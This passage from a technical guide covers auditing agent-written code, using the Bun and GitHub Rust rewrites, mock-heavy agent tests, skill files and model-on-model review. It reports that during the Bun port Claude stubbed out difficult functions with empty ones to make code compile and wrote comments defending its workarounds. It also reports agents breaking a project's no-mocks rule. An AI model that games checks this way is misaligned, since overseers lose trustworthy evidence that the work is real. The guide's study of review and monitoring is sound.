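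| Change | Consequence | Permissions | Novelty | Review |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Refund rules | Customers or the shop lose money | Can send payments | New logic | Two people read every line |
| Import of product weights | Wrong postage on every order | Writes to the product database | New supplier | Read every line and work one example by hand |
| Order search for staff | Staff see the wrong orders | Reads customers' details | Copies an existing search | Read the access check, skim the rest |
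| Help page | The page looks odd | None | Copies an existing page | Look at the page |

A reviewer using the second row would have caught the fault in `parcel-weights`. Someone who ranked changes by size or complexity would probably skip a line that multiplies by 2.2046, but someone who followed the number to the postage charge would put that line near the top of the review list.

A crude search can produce a first list. This one finds files that have changed since the last release and that mention refunds, charges, deletions, shell commands or secrets:

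```sh
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=d v2.3..HEAD |
  xargs grep -lE 'refund|charge|DELETE FROM|exec\(|process\.env'
```

Ranking doesn't have to be very accurate to beat chance. If it puts only four of the ten bad functions in the top 500, a reviewer who reads those 500 could catch up to four. A random sample of 500 would contain an average of 0.5 bad functions.

The ranking can still be wrong without anyone noticing, because people don't read the code at the bottom of the list. Reading a small random sample of that code is a useful check. If a hundred supposedly harmless functions include several that handle customer data, the ranking needs to change.

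### What replaced reading in the Bun port

Some teams have accepted so much code that even the top of the list is too long to read. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) names Shopify, X and Discord alongside Bun and GitHub as companies rewriting large programs. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft moved the software behind Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Sumner's account of Bun is the most useful to an auditor because it lists what went wrong as well as what worked. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model that did the rewrite.

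Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Its developers kept fixing the kinds of crashes and memory leaks that Rust's compiler can often prevent. Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take three engineers a year, with no other improvements in the meantime, so the team would never have done it.

Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the resulting instructions in a file called `PORTING.md`. A second file recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both, then tried them on three files before having Claude apply them to all 1,448.

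At the peak, 64 instances of Claude worked at once. Separate instances looked for faults in each change, a method covered in the next section. None of the first full draft ran. Claude then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

Bun's test suite made the result believable. It was older than the port and written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running, and merged the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner also read "a lot of the code" with the two versions side by side.

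The rewrite's speed also helped. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month rewrite can turn into two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one then has to copy. In eleven days the old program hardly changes, so it remains a fixed target to compare the new one against.

### What comparison with old behaviour can show

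By July 2026 the team knew of 19 regressions introduced by the port and had fixed them all. The full test suite had caught none of them. Nineteen is a small number for a million new lines, but it includes only the faults that someone had noticed, and the new version was still a preview.

Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages and does something different. Here is one, shortened:

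```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig adds the file in every build. Rust removes a `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from the version that users receive, so the file was never added there. The development server's live reloading then failed for some projects, while the developers' own debug builds worked. Side-by-side reading is weak against this kind of fault because readers are more likely to approve code that looks like a close match.

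Another regression came from a temporary value left in the code. Claude had set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment calling it a stand-in, where the original used a far larger number. That cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. No test was big enough to reach the limit. A search for words such as "stand-in", "placeholder" and "until" might have found the problem in seconds, and any team accepting this much code should run such a search.

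A second limit of the method is that it treats the old program's behavior as correct, including its bugs. In the same fault, the smaller block exposed an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. Bun's developers found and fixed 128 older bugs in the first Rust version, but checking for agreement with the old version couldn't have revealed them.

A difference in behaviour isn't always a fault. One of Bun's tests gives it a file nested 25,000 levels deep and passes only if Bun reports an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level and could read the file, so the test failed because the program had improved. Someone has to decide which behaviour is right, and an agent told only to make the tests pass might decide wrongly.

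So comparison is strong evidence only about the inputs the tests cover. After merging, Sumner's team widened coverage with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. The fuzzing ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. The team also went through eleven rounds of automated security review.

Rust gives reviewers a natural way to rank what remains, because code that the compiler can't check for memory errors must be in a block marked `unsafe`. In July those blocks held about 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines. At the careful rate, one person could read them in 23 working days, which is reasonable for software that so many people run.

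### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub used agents to move the Copilot runtime, the harness for its own agent, from TypeScript to Rust piece by piece. The migration produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in model use. Stephen Toub led the work, and the summary of Toub (2026), *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

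According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub made the move through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while it kept releasing new versions. The old and new code could call each other during the move. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it needs temporary connecting code that someone has to remove later.

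Moving code in pieces makes faults easier for a reviewer to locate. If something breaks after the fortieth pull request, the team can check that pull request first and revert it alone. Merging Bun all at once gave up this advantage but made the project much shorter.

Splitting the code into smaller pieces still didn't make it practical to read in full. If the 128 pull requests carried the whole runtime, they averaged about 6,250 lines each, which would take more than fifteen hours to read carefully. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, which Jovanović calls true only in a narrow sense, since teammates built parts of it and reviewed the work.

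Both projects had a working program to imitate. But a team that asks an agent for a new feature has no old behaviour to compare it with, and the agent often writes the tests too.

### Tests that agents write

An agent's tests can pass without touching the part of the program that matters. One way this happens is through mocks, which are stand-ins for something a test would rather not use, such as a payment service. Suppose Claude writes this test for the shop's checkout:

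```js
test("charges the customer once", async () => {
  const payments = { charge: jest.fn(() => ({ ok: true })) };
  await checkout({ total: 12.5 }, payments);
  expect(payments.charge).toHaveBeenCalledTimes(1);
});
```

The stand-in payment service accepts any amount and reports success. If the real service expects pence and the checkout sends pounds, the test still passes, but the shop charges 12.5 pence, or nothing, for an order of £12.50.

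Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and they let a test suite exercise payment code without charging real cards. Hora and Robbes examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 to find out whether agents rely on mocks too much. They counted a commit as adding a mock if it introduced a name containing a word like "mock", "stub" or "fake" into a test file. In a manual check of 100 such commits, 94 were classified correctly.

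Agents turned out to work on tests more than people did. They added or changed tests in 23% of their commits, against 13% of the others, which is a point in their favour. Of the commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' added mocks, against 26% of the rest. (The paper's abstract gives the 36% as a share of all the agents' commits, but its tables show that it applies only to commits involving tests.)

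Projects differ in how much they use mocks, so it is fairer to compare agents with people inside the same repository. The gap is still there, mainly in the repositories where agents are most active:

| Repositories | Agents' test commits with mocks | Other test commits with mocks | Size of effect |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 282 with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% | Negligible |
| 179 with 50 or more | 36% | 28% | Small |

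These are medians. The comparison also includes some agents' work on the wrong side, because a commit without a trailer counts as human.

Hora and Robbes didn't judge whether each mock was necessary, leaving that to later work, so their study doesn't show that the tests were over-mocked, despite the question in its title. They also report that agents use a narrower range of stand-ins than people do. But they only checked whether each type appeared at least once in a repository, and people had made about ten times as many of the commits that added mocks, which gave people many more chances to use each type.

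Agents probably use mocks slightly more than their human colleagues, and a reviewer should check what each mock replaces. At least one test of the checkout should use the payment company's test service, which behaves like the real one without moving money. A reviewer can also break the code on purpose. If someone changes the total to zero and every test still passes, none of the tests checks the amount.

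### Why skills should come first in a review

Reviewing a skill can catch a fault before an agent writes it into code, and a skill takes far less time to read than the code. The wrong conversion in `parcel-weights` was a single line, and if a reviewer had checked it in October, the recall would have been unnecessary.

The Bun port shows the same leverage on a larger scale. `PORTING.md` wasn't packaged as a skill, but it served as one, since every instance of Claude followed it while translating 1,448 files. Gaps in the instructions also affected many instances at once. About two minutes into the first full run, several were using Git commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to stop and have Claude add a rule against it.

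Later, when told to get the code compiling, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty ones. It also started writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that the reviewing instances must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped after "one prompt edit and a few hours". Correcting it by hand would have meant finding every place it had occurred.

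The amount of reading is also manageable. Fifty skills of 100 lines each come to 5,000 lines, or a little over four days at the careful rate. Skills should be read more slowly than code, because the reviewer has to check each statement against the project, but even at a quarter of the speed the job takes less than a month. Reviewers can start with commonly used skills and those that touch money or customer data.

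#### A sound skill doesn't certify the code

The case for starting with skills is limited because models don't always follow them. For example, the `CLAUDE.md` file of browser-use, a popular open-source project, has a rule that agents must never use mocks in tests except in place of the language model. Hora and Robbes found five commits in which agents had added mocks to the project, and two of the five seemed to break the rule.

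Five commits are too few to estimate how often agents disobey, and the count leaves out every commit in which an agent obeyed by not using a mock. The rule may also be newer than the commits. But Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` in every session, so a rule there should be among the hardest to miss. A skill is easier to miss, because the agent may never invoke it or compaction may drop it.

Suppose Claude invokes a well-written skill in 80% of the sessions where it applies, and follows a given rule in 90% of those. Claude then follows the rule in 72% of the sessions where the skill applies. In the other 28%, it does whatever it would have done without the rule, and nothing in the repository shows which commits came from those sessions.

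A fault in a skill is therefore a good reason to inspect the commits made under it, even though the fault won't have affected all of them. But reviewers shouldn't skip a commit just because the skill is sound, particularly if the commit ranks high for consequence or permissions. If a rule must always hold, the team should enforce it with a test or a hook. For example, a script that rejects new mocks in the checkout tests would work whether or not Claude had read the skill.

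## Using models to review what models wrote

People can't read everything that coding agents write, so many teams have a second model read it, as Sumner did for the Bun port. A model can review a pull request in minutes for a few dollars, but it may overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

### How automated review works now

Claude Code's `/code-review` command is a bundled skill that reviews any commits on a branch missing from its upstream copy, plus any uncommitted changes. It normally starts a subagent with its own context window. The subagent follows the project's `CLAUDE.md` and reports bugs and ways to simplify the code. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, the low and medium effort settings report only the highest-confidence findings, while higher settings cover more and raise more false alarms.

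The user normally decides what to do about each finding. With the `--fix` option, Claude edits the code right after the review. Claude Code's `/rewind` command can't undo edits made by a background review, so the user has to revert them with Git.

Anthropic also runs a paid service that reviews pull requests on GitHub. Several agents look for different kinds of problem, and another step checks their findings against how the code behaves. The service comments on the relevant lines and labels each finding as important, minor or older than the pull request. It doesn't approve or block pull requests, but a team can write its own rule to stop a merge when there are important findings. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

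OpenAI's reviewer for Codex can search the whole repository and run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these abilities helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. The same underlying model writes and reviews code for Codex, but the review prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes the change as "made by another engineer". Codex can return its findings in a structured format, which a program posts as comments. The change's author decides whether to act on them.

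### How many faults reviewers find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They took 1,000 bugs from open-source projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found later. They didn't tell the reviewing agent that there was a bug, and they counted a review as successful if one of the agent's top five findings described it.

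*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) reports a similar test on 174 bugs, using GPT-5.2 and smaller models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) also measures false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong selected 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, along with 150 correct functions. Models read each function several times, and Dong counted a function as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

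| Test | Reviewer | Faults found | Correct code wrongly flagged |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% | No correct code in the test |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2 or GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | About 33% | No correct code in the test |
| Dong | GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Dong | Three model families, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% |

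Part of the spread comes from newer models. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best Claude model's score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months. The faults in Dong's study were also unusually hard to spot because the functions had already passed some tests. Three model families all missed the same 57 of the 110 faults, and two model raters judged that the written specification didn't settle the right answer in 44 of those cases.

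Bugs in a private codebase may be even harder to detect. When Yang and colleagues ran agents on 800 tasks from one company's repositories, detection fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to recognise.

#### What false alarms cost

Making a reviewer more suspicious is an easy way to catch more faults, but it can also lead the reviewer to flag more correct code. Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover. Over eight readings, the share of faults it found rose by 30.9 percentage points, and the share of correct code it flagged rose by 20.7 points. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave older models, including GPT-4o, correct and buggy versions of the same programs. The models rejected more of the correct versions when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

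Suppose 100 of a team's 1,000 changes contain a fault, and its reviewer performs like the one in Dong's eight-reading test. It would flag 30 of the faulty changes and 144 of the correct ones, so about 1 alarm in 6 would be right. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for whether a finding is worth reporting:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

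Suppose about 1 in 6 findings is correct. If checking a finding takes ten minutes, a correct one saves two hours and a false alarm wastes five more minutes, the team saves about six minutes per finding on average. If only 1 in 12 were correct, the team would lose nearly five minutes per finding.

Companies' own figures can make false alarms look rarer than they are. Anthropic's engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect, according to *Claude Code Gets Automated PR Review With Multi-Agent Bug Detection*, but that figure wouldn't include bad comments that engineers ignored. A tool can also write mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. Pereira and colleagues' model judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

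### The alternative is often no review

These reviewers miss a lot, but *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most agent-written pull requests on GitHub get no review at all. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests and detected an AI review on only 8.8% of them, though some AI reviewers leave no signature to detect.

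*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its reviewer. The figure counts comments rather than bugs, but it is still a big change, since people had often only skimmed pull requests before.

In Yang and colleagues' test of automated review, Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, at an average cost of about three dollars per pull request. The human reviewers had caught half of all the bugs, so the two together would have caught 82.1%. Agents did better on severe bugs, but people were much better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

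A model can open the file that contains a bug and still not understand the bug. Across the six frontier models in the test, agents opened the right file in 95.6% of runs but described the bug correctly in 56.2%.

### When author and reviewer miss the same fault

The main objection to having models review models' code is that the reviewing model may miss the same errors the writing model makes. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write.

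Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss a share *m* of faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a given fault is

P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the rate if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap. If each misses 20%, the results are:

| Correlation | Calculation | Both miss | Share of the author's missed faults that the reviewer catches |
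| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 20% | 0% |

A reviewer that catches 80% of faults overall may catch only 40% of those left by a similar model. The buggy code in Yang and colleagues' test goes back to 2015, so people probably wrote most of it, and the results may overstate how well models review agent-written code.

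Similarly, OpenAI's reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Authors changed their code after 53% of its comments on people's pull requests and 46% of its comments on Codex's. Trębacz and colleagues think this small gap suggests that the reviewer is still similarly effective on Codex's code, but the comparison leaves out faults the reviewer didn't mention.

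#### Evidence from outside programming

Some studies have measured how often models make the same errors, though none of these studies tested code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used leaderboard questions and résumés, two models often agreed when both were wrong, and more accurate models did so more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

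In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. That figure can't be used directly in the formula because it is based on the sizes of errors, not on whether a reviewer missed something.

#### Evidence from code

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) ran a small test on code, planting bugs in sets of five functions. Claude found every textbook error. Bugs that broke the rules of a specialised field were harder to find, and four models from three companies all missed a violation of a medical coding rule in every run. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude said in all five runs that the swapped values were the official ones, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. A different model therefore helps if it happens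 to have the rule right.

In Yang and colleagues' larger test, combining reviews from three different models found slightly fewer bugs than combining three reviews from the same model. Adding a human reviewer may help more. Human reviewers missed half of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%, so if their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 14% of bugs. The actual overlap was 17.9%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.17 between their errors.

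### Do models favour their own code?

Jin and Chen cite earlier research in which model judges preferred text that resembled their own. For code, the evidence is mixed. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and review their own and each other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program. These are the shares that passed hidden tests:

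| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's drafts improved more when Claude reviewed them than when GPT-5.5 did. Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed three of Claude's ten failed drafts, but Claude's drafts got worse overall under GPT-5.5's review because it also broke 13 that had worked, sometimes by replacing a sound method with a new one. If the reviewer had only reported problems, those drafts would have stayed unchanged until someone acted on its comments.

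Dong's results show how a strict threshold for blocking code can look like favouritism. A stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code blocked fewer faulty functions than GPT-5.6 Terra, a gap of 26.4 points over eight readings. But when Dong counted every finding, including those rated too minor to block the code, the stronger model flagged 59.1% of the faulty functions and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 34.5%.

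Models can also recognise many of their own faults when told what to look for. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 of their own programs with proven security flaws and asked for a security review. The models called 70 vulnerable, but because every program had a flaw, a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared four products on GitHub, and three of them left more comments on their own pull requests than on those of other products. A few heavily reviewed pull requests accounted for most of the difference, and more comments don't necessarily make a review better. Overall, these studies give a team little reason to reject a reviewer just because it is the same model as the author.

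### How a shared skill misleads both

Skills add a cause of correlated errors that is unrelated to how the models were trained. If the author model and the reviewer model load the same skill, both can rely on a mistake in it.

Suppose Claude uses `parcel-weights`, the skill with the wrong conversion from pounds to kilograms, to write code that imports product weights. A second session then reviews the change in the same repository. Claude may invoke the skill again because it matches the code under review. It would then read that the code should multiply by 2.2046, see that it does, and approve the change.

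Suppose the reviewer notices the wrong conversion 80% of the time when it hasn't loaded the skill, but always accepts the conversion when it has. If it loads the skill in 70% of reviews, it will catch the error in 0.3 × 80% = 24% of reviews. Adding reviewers or changing the model wouldn't help much if the reviewers all read the same skill.

A mistake in `CLAUDE.md` could be worse, because Anthropic's hosted reviewer reads that file and flags new code that breaks its rules. If the wrong conversion were there, the reviewer might flag a correct one as a violation.

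The author's explanations can mislead a reviewer in the same way. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model accepted code that didn't do what a code comment and the pull request's description both said it should. If an agent wrote the project's own `code-review` skill, it set the standard for its own work, as it can with `/verify`.

### Setting up a more independent review

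When a fault in the code would be expensive, the reviewer should work from the code and from requirements the author didn't write. The following steps apply this to the shop's import of product weights.

1. **Make a clean copy.** These commands leave out the project's history, skills and standing instructions, including `AGENTS.md`, the instruction file that Codex reads:

   ```sh
   mkdir ../shop-review
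   git archive HEAD | tar -x -C ../shop-review
   git diff main...HEAD -- . ':!.claude' ':!CLAUDE.md' \
     ':!AGENTS.md' > ../shop-review/change.diff
   cd ../shop-review
   rm -rf .claude CLAUDE.md AGENTS.md
   ```

Personal skills load in every project, so the review should run in a container or under a separate user account. If the change includes a skill, someone should inspect the skill separately.

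2. **Add requirements from a human source.** This could be the supplier's documentation or a customer's request, but not Claude's summary of either. A worked example is especially useful, such as a 10-pound parcel that should be recorded as 4.54 kilograms.

3. **Write tests before reading the code.** *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that a second agent can inherit the author's misunderstanding from its code, explanations or tests. A session that has only the requirements can write tests without that influence.

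4. **Review in a fresh session.** A different model is preferable if it has done well on the team's own tests. The prompt should ask for faults with evidence, tell the model to treat code comments as claims to check, and forbid it to edit the code.

5. **Have a person decide.** The person reproduces each serious finding and settles any question that the requirements leave open.

The second step matters most. In one of Zietsman's experiments, the functions' descriptions accidentally stated the rules that the code broke, so the reviewer could find the bugs by comparing the code with its description. Zietsman had to remove the rules to make the test meaningful. A team should write its rules down so that its reviewer can make the same comparison.

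Agents already struggle with bugs that depend on knowing the project, and removing project context makes this worse. Yang and colleagues recommend giving reviewers more project knowledge. A team can combine the two approaches by running an ordinary review on every change and an isolated one on high-risk code, such as code that handles payments or customer data. It can also give the isolated reviewer project facts that a person has checked.

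### Testing a reviewer with planted faults

A team can measure its reviewer model by giving it changes with known faults and counting how many of the faults it finds. Bugs the team has already fixed are a good source. For each bug, the team has the model review the pull request that introduced it, with the code as it was then. The team can also add faults to recent changes by hand, such as a wrong unit or a missing permission check.

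The test also needs changes with no known faults, to measure false alarms. The reviewer must not be able to find the answers, so the tester removes later commits and any notes about the planted faults. Zietsman had to repeat part of one experiment because Gemini had read the specification files on the computer before answering.

A finding counts only if it describes the planted fault, since a reviewer can flag the right file for the wrong reason. Someone also has to read every alarm on the supposedly clean changes. When Dong did this in tests with scientific results and data, some of the alarms identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

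If the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted faults, it scores 75%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. If it finds a smaller share of the faults the authoring model actually made than of similarly difficult faults made by people, that would suggest the two models share blind spots. Having it review the same changes with and without the project's skills would show whether the skills mislead it.

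The score covers only the kinds of fault in the test. Claude scored 100% on Zietsman's textbook bugs and 0% on some of the specialist ones, so the choice of bugs largely determines the result. If a model chooses the faults, it may leave out the ones a similar model would miss. People have the same problem, since they can't plant violations of rules they don't know about.

A model that reviews skills needs its own test, because a model judge in the earlier experiment picked the better of two skills less than half the time. The tester could plant `TZ=UTC` in one skill and a wrong conversion in another, then see whether the reviewer flags them. Whenever a fault reaches customers, the team should add it to the test, along with any skill that contributed to it.
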